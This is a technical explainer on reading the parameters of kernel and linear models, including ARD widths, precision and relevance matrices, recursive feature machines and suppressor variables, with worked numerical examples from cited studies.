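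Williams and Rasmussen, in *Gaussian Processes for Regression*, gave a Gaussian process a separate weight w = 1/σ² for each input. In one test, they predicted the position of a robot arm from its two joint angles, using 200 training examples. They also used Neal's harder version, which added slightly noisy copies of both angles and two inputs of pure noise. For one coordinate of the position, the fitted weights correspond to widths σ of about 2.0 and 2.1 for the true angles, and about 660 and 770 for the noise inputs. The extra inputs barely worsened the predictions. The test error was 1.138 with all six inputs and 1.126 with only the true two, on a scale where the lowest possible error was 1.

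People soon valued ARD for explaining models as well as improving them. In a University of Southampton doctoral thesis on interpretable modelling, Kandola cites Gibbs's (1997) observation that the easiest way to make a model interpretable is to give its parameters clear meanings, and then discusses ARD.

### Why the marginal likelihood widens an irrelevant input

A Gaussian process usually learns its widths by maximising the marginal likelihood, whose logarithm contains one term that rewards fit and another that penalises flexibility. To see how these terms act on an irrelevant input j, suppose two examples differ only on that input. Let the process variance be 1 and the noise variance 0.1. Let k be the kernel value between the two examples, which rises from 0 to 1 as the width of input j grows.

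If both answers are 1, the fit and flexibility terms are −0.91 and −0.10 at k = 0, for a total of −1.00. At k = 1 they are −0.48 and +0.78, for a total of 0.30. The difference of 1.31 means that the answers are 3.7 times as probable under a very wide kernel as under a very narrow one. This is because a wide kernel concentrates probability on pairs of answers that nearly agree, as these do, while a narrow kernel lets the answers differ freely and so spreads probability over many possible pairs.

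Now suppose the answers are 1 and −1, so that input j seems to matter. The total is again −1.00 at k = 0. At k = 1, where the kernel is very wide, the fit term falls to −10 and the total to −9.22, which makes these answers about 3,700 times less probable than at k = 0. Optimisation therefore widens the kernel for an input as long as the answers don't depend on it, and stops when further widening would worsen the fit.

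Cai demonstrates this with 120 examples of a function of two inputs, only the first of which affects the answer. The fitted widths were about 1.7 and 140. The prediction followed a curve when Cai varied the first input and stayed almost flat when Cai varied the second. The second width remained finite for the same reason as in kernel averaging. The slope of the marginal likelihood also contains a factor of 1/σ³, so widening the kernel further improves the likelihood less and less.

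Cai's example is easy, with plenty of data and few, uncorrelated inputs. For harder problems, people should check that the whole model works before they interpret its widths. mogp-emulator's *Procedure* sets out the same order for emulators, which are fast statistical substitutes for slow computer simulations. Users validate the emulator's predictions before they treat the widths as measures of importance.

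### A narrow width can reflect curvature

A width describes how quickly the fitted function changes direction along an input. The input's importance for prediction is a different quantity, and the two can diverge widely. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Projection Predictive Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, showed this with a simulation in which eight inputs were equally important by design. The answer was a sum of eight sine functions, one for each input, plus a little noise:

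fⱼ(xⱼ) = Aⱼ sin(φⱼ xⱼ)

The inputs varied uniformly from −1 to 1. The frequency φⱼ rose in even steps from π/10, which gives almost a straight line, to π, which gives a full wave. The researchers set each amplitude Aⱼ so that every function had a variance of 1. Losing any one input would therefore add the same amount to the squared error.

Researchers fitted a Gaussian process to 300 examples by maximising the marginal likelihood, took the inverse of each input's width as its relevance, and averaged the results over 200 simulated datasets. Inputs with nearly straight functions scored far lower than inputs with curved ones, even though the straightest function covers a larger range (about −1.72 to 1.72) than the most curved one (−1.41 to 1.41).

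A Gaussian process can represent a strong linear effect with a wide kernel because a separate parameter, σ_f, sets the overall size of the function's variations. When the width σ is much larger than Δ, the function's values at two points Δ apart typically differ by about σ_fΔ/σ. With σ_f = 10 and a width of 10, moving one unit along the input typically changes the function by 1.0. With σ_f = 1 and a width of 1, the typical change is 0.9. Judged by width alone, the first input would seem ten times less relevant, although its effect is about the same. The data often determine the ratio σ_f/σ better than either parameter alone.

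Kernel averaging has no σ_f, so a very wide kernel does remove the input from the prediction. A linear effect still doesn't need as narrow a kernel as a strongly curved one, because on a straight line the errors from neighbours on either side cancel, except near the edges of the data. These experiments used Gaussian processes, so the size of the bias in kernel-averaging networks remains uncertain.

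### Measuring the effect on predictions instead

The remedy is to fit the model with the widths but measure relevance from its predictions. Piironen and Vehtari remove an input, fit a smaller model whose predictions match the full model's as closely as possible, and record the remaining mismatch. In the simulation with eight equally important inputs, the average mismatch was the same for each.

On three real datasets, they built models by repeatedly adding the input that reduced the mismatch most. These models needed fewer inputs to come close to the full model's accuracy than models that added inputs in order of width. But the search is slow because it fits many Gaussian processes. It took about 40 minutes for a dataset with 13 inputs and 15 hours for one with 102, whereas reading the widths takes no extra computation.

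Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2017), in *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis*, proposed two cheaper measures that need only the full model:

- The KL method moves one input by a tiny amount at each training example and measures how much the predicted distribution changes. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions.) With Gaussian noise and constant uncertainty, the result is the steepness of the prediction divided by its standard deviation. The method averages this over the examples.
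- The VAR method lets one input vary over the values that are plausible given the other inputs, and computes the variance of the resulting predictions. It also averages over the training examples.

In repeats of the simulation with uniform inputs, both methods still gave higher relevance to the inputs with curved functions, although the bias was much smaller than with the widths. With normally distributed inputs, both methods gave all eight inputs almost equal relevance.

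Much of the remaining bias in the KL method arises because a wave has to go up and down to achieve the same variance as a line that only goes up, so it is steeper on average. The average steepness of the most curved function is 1.6 times that of the straightest for uniform inputs, but only 1.2 times for normal inputs with the standard deviation used in the experiment. Cai recommends a related score, the average squared slope, to avoid confusing rapid variation with a large effect. For the functions in the simulation with uniform inputs, however, this score would still be 3.3 times as high for the most curved function as for the straightest. It improves on the width, since the frequencies differ by a factor of ten, but it doesn't measure predictive importance either.

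In tests on five real datasets, ranking inputs with the KL or VAR method gave better predictions than ranking them by width, mainly when the model used only the three or four top-ranked inputs. The new rankings also varied less from one random training set to another. In the Boston housing data, the width method ranked each of three inputs first almost equally often, while both new methods ranked the same input first in most of the 50 training sets.

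The sensitivity measures can also give a separate value at each example, whereas a width is a single number for the whole model. Paananen and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a medical measurement that is uninformative for most patients but clearly shows how far the disease has progressed in a few. An average relevance would hide how useful the measurement is for those few.

### Where to draw the line

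Widths rank the inputs, but deciding which to keep requires a cutoff. Cai lists several rules for choosing one. One is a fixed limit, like the width of 1 in Amato and colleagues' method, which is simple but arbitrary. Another is to sort the inputs by relevance and cut at the largest gap. This works when the relevant and irrelevant inputs form two distinct groups, but values that decline smoothly leave no clear gap.

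A better rule compares the real inputs with one known to be irrelevant. The analyst adds a column of random numbers to the data, refits the model and checks the column's relevance. The column contains no information about the answer, so its relevance shows how high an input can score by chance. The analyst keeps the real inputs that score clearly higher. Unlike a fixed limit, this cutoff is specific to the dataset and model. One random column gives only one chance result, so it is safer to use several or repeat the procedure. A shuffled copy of a real input also works, and has the advantage of keeping that input's range and distribution.

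Plain random columns are less convincing when the real inputs correlate with one another, because an irrelevant input may correlate with a relevant one and so look more useful than random numbers would. The knockoff method, which Candès and colleagues introduced in 2018, deals with this by constructing an artificial partner for every input. The partners have the same pattern of correlations as the originals but contain no further information about the answer once the original inputs are known. An irrelevant input is therefore as likely to score below its partner as above it, so the number of inputs that score well below their partners indicates how many irrelevant ones score above theirs by a similar margin.

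Knockoffs let the analyst set a limit on the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant inputs among those selected. The guarantee requires a good model of how the inputs are distributed, which may be hard to obtain. Cai describes adapting knockoffs to kernel models as an active area of research.

### Weak signals among many inputs

As the number of inputs increases, it becomes harder to separate weakly relevant inputs from irrelevant ones. Cai tested this with 150 examples and three relevant inputs of decreasing strength, adding irrelevant inputs and refitting the widths each time. Even with 40 inputs in total, the two strongest had clearly higher relevance than the irrelevant ones, but the relevance of the weakest had fallen steadily to almost the same level as theirs.

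One reason for this is that with more irrelevant inputs, at least one is more likely to match the answers well by chance, so the highest score among them tends to rise. Cai gives a second reason, which is that the distances between examples become more similar as the number of inputs grows. For independent inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two random examples is 84% of its mean with two inputs but only 19% with 40. This leaves the kernel less contrast between near and far examples for learning the widths.

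Fitting many widths at once can also cause overfitting. Cai cites Qi and colleagues (2004), who found that maximising the marginal likelihood could push widths to extreme values that made predictions worse. They instead chose the widths by estimated leave-one-out performance, the same kind of criterion that kernel-averaging networks use.

Another remedy is to state in the prior that most inputs are probably irrelevant. A spike-and-slab model gives each input an on/off switch and calculates the probability that the switch is on. An analyst can then report that an input has, say, a 70% chance of being relevant, and keep inputs above 50%. The SAAS prior (short for sparse axis-aligned subspace) has a similar effect without switches. It gives each weight 1/σ² a distribution concentrated near zero with a long tail, so most weights stay tiny while a few can become large. Its developers found they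 had to sample many possible sets of weights, and that looking for the single best set didn't work well with many inputs.

Sampling can take hundreds or thousands of times as much computation as evaluating the model once. Cai therefore recommends ordinary ARD for up to about 20 inputs and a few thousand examples, and the methods that need more computation for larger numbers of inputs or when the selection is the scientific result. Some models with explicit on/off switches provably find the right inputs as the data grow, under stated conditions, but no such general proof exists for applying a cutoff to ARD widths.

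### Redundant inputs

Relevance can be divided evenly or unevenly among redundant inputs. If two inputs are exact copies, only the sum of their weights affects the kernel, so any division of that sum gives the same predictions. Suppose a single input has a width of 0.5, and so a weight of 4. If the data instead contain five copies of it with equal weights, each has a weight of 0.8 and a width of 1.12. A cutoff of 1 would keep the single input but reject all five copies, although they contain the same information.

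In the robot-arm test, the copies were slightly noisy, so the originals were marginally better. The original angles had widths of about 2.0 and 2.1, while the copies had widths of about 4.0 and 38. The copies were equally noisy, yet one had about 90 times the weight of the other. Williams and Rasmussen noticed that the copies' weights shrank more slowly during training than those of the pure noise inputs, and inferred that the noise in the copies had little effect on the likelihood. The difference between the copies' weights is therefore weak evidence of how informative each copy is.

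The shuffling test on the Butterfly data shows the same thing. The input log₁₀(X₁ + 5) contains all the information in X₁, because anyone who knows the logarithm can calculate X₁. While X₁ was available, the network could rely on X₁ instead of the logarithm. After the researchers shuffled X₁, the logarithm's width tended to fall. Its earlier width showed how much it contributed alongside X₁, not how well it could predict the answer without X₁.

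Measures based on predictions don't automatically solve this problem. If an analyst removes one of two near-identical inputs, the other still supplies almost the same information, so accuracy hardly changes and each input appears irrelevant on its own. The VAR method has the same weakness. Each input hardly varies once the other is known, so both score near zero.

Removing or shuffling related inputs as a group is a better test of relevance because it shows how much worse the model performs without any of them. Adding inputs one at a time also works if the aim is a small set of useful inputs, since a copy adds almost nothing once the original is in the set. But the excluded inputs may be just as closely related to the target as the included ones, and the choice between them can depend on small chance variations in the data.

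Separate widths also cannot show which combinations of inputs matter, because the kernel has no weight for a combination. If the answer depends only on the sum x₁ + x₂, for example, ARD gives both inputs a moderate width, which does not show that their difference is irrelevant.

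## Centres and precision matrices: reading combinations of inputs

A kernel can show that an answer depends on x₁ + x₂ only if it has a weight for the pair of inputs as well as one for each input. D'Agostino and colleagues built an RBF network with such weights. Its hidden units also have centres, which people often read as typical inputs, but this is safe only if the centres stay among the data.

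### When a centre is a typical input

A designer can choose the centres before training the rest of the network, often with k-means clustering, which divides the examples into groups and puts a centre at the mean of each. K-means ignores the answers, so the centres describe only where the inputs lie. In *Improving the Performance of Radial Basis Function Networks by Learning Center Locations*, Wettschereck and Dietterich say that one attraction of RBF networks is that people can interpret such centres as prototypes.

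Training can also move the centres. At each step, gradient descent shifts centre cₘ in proportion to

λₘ Σₙ rₙ φₙₘ (xₙ − cₘ)

where λₘ is the unit's output weight, φₙₘ is its response to example n, and rₙ is the known answer minus the network's output. If λₘ is positive, the centre moves towards examples where the output is too low and away from those where it is too high. Nothing in the formula keeps it near the data. Suppose that a single input runs from 0 to 1 and the answer rises steadily. A unit with a width of 1 and a centre at 1.5 responds with 0.32 at one end and 0.88 at the other, so it supplies a useful slope even though no example has an input above 1.

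Wettschereck and Dietterich compared fixed and trained centres on pronouncing English words. The network's input was a window of seven letters, coded as 203 bits, and its output was the sound and stress of the middle letter. After training on 1,000 words, the network with fixed centres, chosen by k-means, got 57.0% of the letters right in 1,000 new words, and the network with trained centres got 73.8%.

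The trained centres partly served as feature weights. On validation data, learning a feature weight for each input raised accuracy from 57.7% to 62.4%, and learning the centres alone raised it to 72.2%. Learning both gave only 62.8%, which Wettschereck and Dietterich attribute to training getting stuck because the two sets of parameters can do the same thing. The trained centres differed mainly on the inputs for the middle of the window. If all the centres have the same value for an input, that input cannot affect which centre is nearest, so the shared value reflects the input's lack of importance and need not be typical of anything.

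D'Agostino and colleagues compared k-means centres with trained centres on 20 datasets and found neither clearly better. Where accuracy is similar, k-means centres are the better choice for a model that people want to read.

### Output weights that settle on class centres

Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, gave the output weights of an ordinary classifier a similar meaning. A standard classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of the inputs. To push the probability of the correct class towards 1, training has to keep making the scores larger, so the weights have no natural stopping point. Harmonic loss uses the distance dᵢ between the input and the weights of class i instead:

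pᵢ = (1/dᵢⁿ) / Σⱼ (1/dⱼⁿ)

The designer sets the exponent n. The probability reaches 1 when the distance is 0, so the weights can converge to a finite point. If a class has only one example, that point is the example itself. If it has many different examples, no point is at distance 0 from all of them. The loss also decreases with distance from the other classes, so the weights may not converge to the average of the class's examples.

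The researchers tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a single layer with 784 pixel inputs and 10 outputs. Test accuracy was 92.49% with harmonic loss and 92.50% with the standard loss. Displayed as images, the harmonic weights looked like the ten digits, and most weights near the edges were almost exactly zero. In the standard classifier, the weight on a pixel that is always blank is multiplied by zero, so the examples don't change it during training. In the harmonic version, a nonzero weight on that pixel would add to the distance between the class centre and every image, including the images it should match. The evidence that the weights are class centres is mostly visual, but here the weights became more readable with almost no loss of accuracy.

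### A weight for every pair of inputs

The network of D'Agostino and colleagues replaces the separate widths with a precision matrix P, which all the centres share:

K(x, c) = exp( −½ (x − c)ᵀ P (x − c) )

With two inputs that differ from the centre by δ₁ and δ₂, the squared distance is

P₁₁δ₁² + P₂₂δ₂² + 2P₁₂δ₁δ₂

If P₁₂ is zero, each input has its own width. If all the entries of P equal w, the expression becomes w(δ₁ + δ₂)², so the kernel depends only on the sum of the inputs. The network computes P as UᵀU, where U has zeros below its diagonal, to prevent negative squared distances. Training adjusts the entries of U together with the output weights.

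The eigenvectors of P show which combinations matter. An eigenvector v is a direction that P stretches without turning, so that Pv = γv, and the stretching factor γ is its eigenvalue. A matrix for D inputs has D perpendicular eigenvectors, usually given a length of 1. Measuring the inputs along these directions turns the squared distance into a plain sum:

(x − c)ᵀ P (x − c) = Σₖ γₖ (vₖᵀ(x − c))²

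Each eigenvalue therefore weights one combination of inputs in the distance, and equals 1/σ² for that combination. In the example where every entry of the matrix is w, the eigenvalue is 2w for the direction (0.71, 0.71) and 0 for (0.71, −0.71).

D'Agostino and colleagues interpret the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue as the direction in which the network is most sensitive, and each eigenvalue as the strength of its direction. They call the space spanned by the important directions the active subspace. This interpretation is exact when an eigenvalue is zero, because no kernel changes along that direction, so the output stays constant. Otherwise, the eigenvalue shows only how fast the kernels fall off, and the change in the output also depends on the output weights and the positions of the centres. As with separate widths, a strong but nearly linear effect can therefore have a small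 eigenvalue.

To score a single input j, they add up its entries in all the eigenvectors, ignoring signs and multiplying each entry by the eigenvalue:

importanceⱼ = Σₖ γₖ |vⱼₖ|

They then rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1.

### An example with five trained parameters

Their simplest example has 100 points in two classes. Both classes are Gaussian clouds with the same elongated shape, centred on (1, 1) and (2.8, 2.8). The network has two centres, placed by k-means, and the number of parameters to train is

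M + D + D(D − 1)/2

This counts M output weights, D diagonal entries of U and D(D − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal. With two centres and two inputs, the total is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.

After training, almost all the variation in the output lay along one eigenvector, and the second input scored higher than the first. We can check this result against the known distributions. The two classes are Gaussian with the same shape, so the best boundary is a straight line. Here 3x₂ − 2x₁ is constant along that line, so the second input should count 1.5 times as much as the first.

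The importance scores leave out the sign of x₁, which is negative in the best combination even though points in the second class have higher values of both inputs on average. The inputs have a correlation of 0.985 within each class, and among points with the same x₂, those with a higher x₁ are more likely to belong to the first class. The ranking describes what each input does in this combination. On its own, x₁ separates the classes almost as well as x₂ does (the class means are 2.0 standard deviations apart on x₁ and 2.2 on x₂).

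The matrix quickly becomes too large to read entry by entry as inputs are added. With D inputs, it has D(D + 1)/2 distinct entries. That is 10 for the four inputs of the Iris flower data, 465 for the 30 inputs of a breast cancer dataset and 2,080 for the 64 pixels of a task that separates handwritten 3s from 8s. The digits task has only 357 images, about one for every six entries. Training the centres as well would add 64 parameters per centre.

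Eigenvectors can make such a matrix readable again. On the digits task, only the first eigenvalue was clearly different from zero, so a single direction with 64 entries describes nearly everything the matrix does. When drawn as an image, the importance scores highlighted pixels where the average 3 and the average 8 differ.

### Tests on real and artificial data

D'Agostino and colleagues compared their network with seven other methods, including random forests, boosted trees and a transformer for tables, on 20 real datasets. The version with trained centres was significantly better than all the others on four regression datasets, and the version with k-means centres was significantly better on two classification datasets. Counting both versions as one model raises the total to seven, but gives the model two chances on every dataset. The network was clearly worse on some datasets. For example,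 in identifying types of glass, its better version reached 68.6% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for a random forest.

The researchers also tested the importance scores on one of the datasets, where the task was to predict the resistance of a ship's hull from 21 design variables, five of which had no effect. For a reference ranking, they varied the inputs of the hull simulation slightly at 84 points and averaged the absolute slopes. The precision-matrix network came closest to this reference, and only it and boosted trees identified the five irrelevant variables. The network had just 42 examples, fewer than the 231 entries of its matrix, so its result must have depended heavily on the penalty on large entries.

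The three artificial problems each have ten inputs, and it is known which of them are relevant. In the first ("shell"), one class forms a cloud around the origin and the other lies at a distance of 3 to 4 from the origin, measured on four of the inputs. In the second ("corners"), each of four classes occupies two opposite corners of a cube. The third is a smaller version of the Friedman problem. The table gives the test result of the better version of the network at each sample size.

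| Problem | Relevant inputs | 100 examples | 500 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell (accuracy) | 4 | 65% | 90% | 93% |
| Corners (accuracy) | 3 | 31% | 51% | 55% |
| Friedman (error) | 5 | 0.570 | 0.255 | 0.221 |

With 100 examples of the shell problem, the network classified every training example correctly, but its importance scores were meaningless. With 100 examples of the corners problem, the scores were also poor, and accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With more data, the scores identified the relevant inputs in both problems, and the number of large eigenvalues matched the number of relevant inputs, four for the shell and three for the corners.

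On the Friedman problem, the network separated the relevant inputs from the irrelevant ones at every size, but its ranking of the relevant ones is harder to trust. The answer is

10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise

Here x₄ contributes more to the variance than any other input, nearly four times as much as x₃. The network ranked it first only with 100 examples, unlike the other methods. Curvature is a likely reason. With 100 examples, the network varied along a single direction, whose entries would mostly reflect the slopes of the inputs. With more data it used about five directions, and a straight-line effect like that of x₄ doesn't need a large eigenvalue.

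### The importance formula depends on an arbitrary choice

The formula has a further problem that doesn't depend on the data. Suppose there are three inputs and P is the identity matrix, so all three contribute to the distance in the same way. Every direction is an eigenvector of this matrix, so software may return any three perpendicular directions. The last column of the table shows the diagonal of P for comparison.

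| Matrix | Eigenvectors | Importance scores | Diagonal of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The three input axes | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Identity | First two turned by 45 degrees | 1.41, 1.41, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Identity, with P₁₂ = 0.001 | First two must lie at 45 degrees | 1.41, 1.41, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The function is identical in the first two rows, but the scores differ. Dividing by the largest score does not remove the difference, since it turns the second set into 1, 1 and 0.71. A fitted matrix will rarely have exactly equal eigenvalues, but the last row shows that nearly equal ones cause the same problem. A change of 0.001 in P, too small to affect any prediction noticeably, fixes the eigenvectors at 45 degrees and raises two scores by 41%.

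The shell problem is a realistic case because its classes depend only on the distance from the origin. An ideal matrix would therefore weight the four relevant inputs equally and have four equal eigenvalues. Depending on the eigenvectors, one of these inputs could score 1.73 times as much as another, while the six irrelevant inputs would still score zero. The formula can thus separate relevant from irrelevant inputs, as it did in the tests, but rank the relevant ones arbitrarily.

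The diagonal of P avoids this problem. In terms of the eigenvectors, it squares each entry instead of taking its absolute value:

Pⱼⱼ = Σₖ γₖ vⱼₖ²

This sum is the same for every valid choice of eigenvectors. It also determines the kernel's width, which is 1/√Pⱼⱼ when only input j differs from the centre. When one eigenvalue dominates, the diagonal and the formula rank the inputs in the same order but on different scales. D'Agostino and colleagues fitted the function sin(0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂), for which the ideal matrix has one direction, proportional to (0.1, 0.9). Their formula would score the second input 9 times as high as the first, and the diagonal would score it 81 times as high. Taking the square root of the diagonal also gives a factor of 9.

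### Relevance matrices in prototype classifiers

Generalized matrix learning vector quantization (GMLVQ) learns a similar matrix without kernels or output weights. It stores one or more prototypes for each class and assigns a new input to the class of the nearest prototype. The squared distance is (x − w)ᵀ Λ (x − w), where w is the prototype and the relevance matrix Λ corresponds to P.

For each training example, the method compares the squared distance d₊ to the nearest prototype of the correct class with the squared distance d₋ to the nearest prototype of any other class. The loss is

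(d₊ − d₋) / (d₊ + d₋)

If d₊ is 1 and d₋ is 3, the loss is −0.5, and any negative loss means the example is classified correctly. Training pulls the correct prototype towards the example, pushes the wrong one away, and adjusts Λ to change the distances in the same way. Because prototypes are also pushed away from examples of other classes, a prototype need not be the average member of its class.

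After each step, the method rescales Λ so that its diagonal adds up to 1. *Discriminative Subspace Emersion from learning feature relevances across different populations* (Canducci, Abdi and colleagues, 2025) defines an input's relevance as its diagonal entry in Λ. This entry is the sum of the eigenvalues of Λ, each multiplied by the square of the input's entry in the corresponding unit eigenvector. Relevances can be compared only if the inputs share a common scale, so analysts usually standardise the data first.

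The diagonal cannot show combinations, as an early example makes clear. Schneider, Biehl and Hammer, in *Relevance Matrices in LVQ*, trained a classifier on two elongated clouds of points that lay at different angles, giving each class its own matrix. The matrix for the first class was

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.5156 | −0.4997 |
| Input 2 | −0.4997 | 0.4844 |

For this class, the classifier uses the difference between the two inputs. Raising both by 1 changes the squared distance from the prototype by only 0.0006, while raising one and lowering the other by 1 changes it by about 2. The diagonal entries alone suggest only that the two inputs are about equally relevant. Test accuracy was 90.8% with separate matrices, 77.8% with one shared matrix and 72.3% with one shared set of feature weights.

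Doctors have tested a GMLVQ classifier on adrenal tumours. According to *Urine steroid metabolomics for the differential diagnosis of adrenal incidentalomas*, its developers trained it on 15 steroids in the urine of 139 patients, 40 with cancer and 99 with benign tumours. The classifier compares a patient's steroid profile with prototypes of the two conditions and turns the distances into a risk score. A full matrix for 15 inputs has 120 distinct entries. If that is too many, designers can restrict Λ to two or three directions, which also lets them plot the decision boundaries, as *Visualisation and knowledge discovery from interpretable models* (2020) explains.

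Training often reduces Λ to very few directions. Schneider, Bunte and colleagues (2010), in *Regularization in Matrix Relevance Learning*, found that on an artificial problem with two inputs, one eigenvalue reached 1 and the other 0 within ten passes through the data. In such cases the error sometimes rises on both training and new data, so overfitting isn't the cause. The loss rewards a large difference between the two distances, and training may remove a moderately useful direction to increase that difference. The researchers added a penalty that grows without limit as an eigenvalue approaches zero. Without such a penalty, a zero eigenvalue shows that the classifier ignores a direction, but that direction may still contain useful information.

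Lövdal and Biehl (2024), in *Iterated Relevance Matrix Analysis (IRMA) for the identification of class-discriminative subspaces*, measured how much information a trained classifier can leave unused. They trained GMLVQ on 569 breast tissue samples with 30 measurements each. The trained classifier relied on a single direction, in which measurements 4 and 14 appeared irrelevant. They then trained a second classifier that could not use this direction. It was almost as accurate as the first, and measurements 4 and 14 were its two most important inputs.

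Repeating the procedure gave a series of classifiers, each unable to use the directions that earlier ones had used. Accuracy stayed high for the first four and fell to about 84% for the fifth. Five of the 30 measurements had a relevance below 0.02 in all of the first four classifiers, which is much better evidence that they are dispensable than a low relevance in a single classifier.

### Recursive feature machines

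A recursive feature machine obtains its matrix from the slopes of its own predictions. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, introduced the method. It first fits an ordinary kernel model f and computes the gradient ∇f(xᵢ), the list of slopes with respect to every input, at each training example. It then forms the average gradient outer product:

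G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The next round uses G as the matrix in the kernel's distance and fits the model again. The method alternates between these two steps, so inputs and combinations that strongly affect the predictions count for more in each new fit.

The diagonal entry of G for an input is the average squared slope of the prediction with respect to that input. Cai recommends the same score for Gaussian processes, and in both cases it favours rapidly varying effects. Each off-diagonal entry is the average product of the slopes for two inputs. If the prediction depends only on x₁ + x₂, the two slopes are equal everywhere, so all four entries are equal and the leading eigenvector points along the sum. In GMLVQ and the precision-matrix network, the matrix is instead trained to reduce the loss, and its link to the slopes is less direct.

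Radhakrishnan and colleagues also propose that ordinary deep networks learn in a similar way. If W is a layer's weight matrix, they expect WᵀW to be proportional to the average gradient outer product for the inputs to that layer. Across 121 classification tasks, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85.

They used this to examine a deep network that detected lipstick in photographs of faces with 90.8% accuracy. The diagonals of both matrices highlighted the eyes. To check this, they replaced the lips in every test image with one person's lips, and accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points. Replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2 points, to slightly above chance. The network therefore relied on the eyes more than the lips, as the diagonals had indicated.

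Recursive feature machines are also accurate on tables of data. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and Belkin, 2025) combines them with a tree that adapts the model to different parts of the data. This method performed best overall against 31 others on 100 regression datasets, and was competitive on 200 classification datasets. Researchers have since applied recursive feature machines to the internal activity of language models, as in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025).

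## Weights in a sum: what their sign and size tell

Unlike a feature weight inside a distance, a weight in a sum has a sign, which shows whether a larger input raises or lowers the output. The simplest network with such weights is a single neuron that predicts the probability p of a yes-or-no outcome:

z = b + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Statisticians call this model logistic regression. Solving the second equation for z gives

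z = log( p/(1 − p) )

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of the outcome, so z is the log-odds. If input j rises by 1 while the other inputs stay the same, the log-odds rise by wⱼ, which multiplies the odds by e^(wⱼ). A weight of 0.69 doubles the odds and a weight of −0.69 halves them. The effect on the probability depends on the starting probability. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 50% to 67%, but it raises 90% only to 95%.

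The size of a weight also depends on the input's unit. A weight of 0.05 per year of age becomes 0.5 if age is in decades. Analysts therefore usually standardise each input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Each weight then gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in its input. This makes weights comparable within a dataset, but not between datasets. If ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, the standardised weight for age is 1.0. Among students whose ages have a standard deviation of 2 years, it is 0.1, although each year of age has the same effect in both groups.

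Scale also affects training, because many methods penalise large weights. A distance in kilometres needs a weight 1,000 times as large as the same distance in metres, so the penalty shrinks that weight much more.

### When an unrelated input gets a large weight

Suppose x₁ = y + e and x₂ = e, where y is the answer and e is a disturbance unrelated to it. The best predictor is x₁ − x₂, which equals y exactly. The second input gets a weight of −1, equal in magnitude to the weight of the first, although x₂ alone is useless for predicting y.

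The weight on x₂ describes the computation correctly. If x₂ is higher by 1 and x₁ is the same, more of x₁ must be disturbance, so y must be lower by 1. This holds only when x₁ is fixed, so we can't conclude from the weight that high values of x₂ go with low values of y. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it removes unwanted variation from another input.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned brain researchers against reading a classifier's weights as a map of the brain signal in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One electrode may pick up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and another only the heartbeat. The classifier subtracts the second from the first to remove the heartbeat, so a researcher who reads its weights as a map will wrongly include the second electrode. In the worst case, a surgeon might use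 such a map to decide where to cut.

In another of their examples, the input unrelated to the class gets the larger weight. The two classes have means of 1.5 and −1.5 on channel 1 and the same mean on channel 2. The best linear classifier uses x₁ + 2x₂. Because the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, adding twice channel 2 cancels much of the noise in channel 1. The noise variance falls from 1.02 to 0.42, which lowers the error rate from about 7% to 1%. The weight on channel 2 is large partly because that channel varies much less than channel 1. After standardisation, it is still 43% of the weight on channel 1.

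A more general version, from *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, shows how far standardising can help. Let the first input be a times the signal plus d times a distractor, and let the second be c times the distractor. To cancel the distractor, the second weight must be −d/c times the first, so its relative size grows without limit as c approaches zero. If the signal and the distractor vary equally and independently, standardising the inputs changes the ratio of the second weight's size to the first's to d/√(a² + d²). This ratio is always below 1, but it reaches about 0.95 when the distractor is three times as strong as the signal in the first input.

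Removing an input and measuring the loss of accuracy doesn't expose a suppressor, because the model needs it. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that researchers often use this test to check explanations, so an explanation that marks a suppressor as important will pass. They give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model may need age to judge whether a reading is high. The problem also affects SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for scoring the inputs of any model, and choosing a simple model doesn't avoid it.

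### Turning weights into patterns

The 2013 paper proposes a correction for linear models. It replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output, divided by the variance of the output:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

In the first example, the output is y. Its covariance with x₁ equals the variance of y, and its covariance with x₂ is zero, so the result is (1, 0). In the two-channel example, the covariance of channel 2 with the output x₁ + 2x₂ is −0.30 + 2 × 0.15 = 0, so the correction again gives the unrelated input a value of zero.

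Haufe and colleagues call the original weights a filter, which extracts the signal, and the corrected values a pattern, which shows which inputs contain it. They compared both with the true pattern on 100 simulated datasets, each with 64 channels and a distractor much stronger than the signal. Logistic regression weights had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalising the absolute sizes of the weights, which sets many of them to zero, raised this to 0.65, and penalising their squares raised it to 0.76. The corrected patterns reached between 0.96 and 0.99. Sparse weights are therefore not much safer to interpret, since the few that remain may include suppressors.

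The correction depends on how well the model has isolated the signal. If part of the heartbeat remains in the output, the heartbeat electrode will covary with the output and appear in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues therefore suggest checking the model's accuracy on new data before interpreting its pattern. If two brain processes tend to occur together, the pattern for one will also include channels that record only the other.

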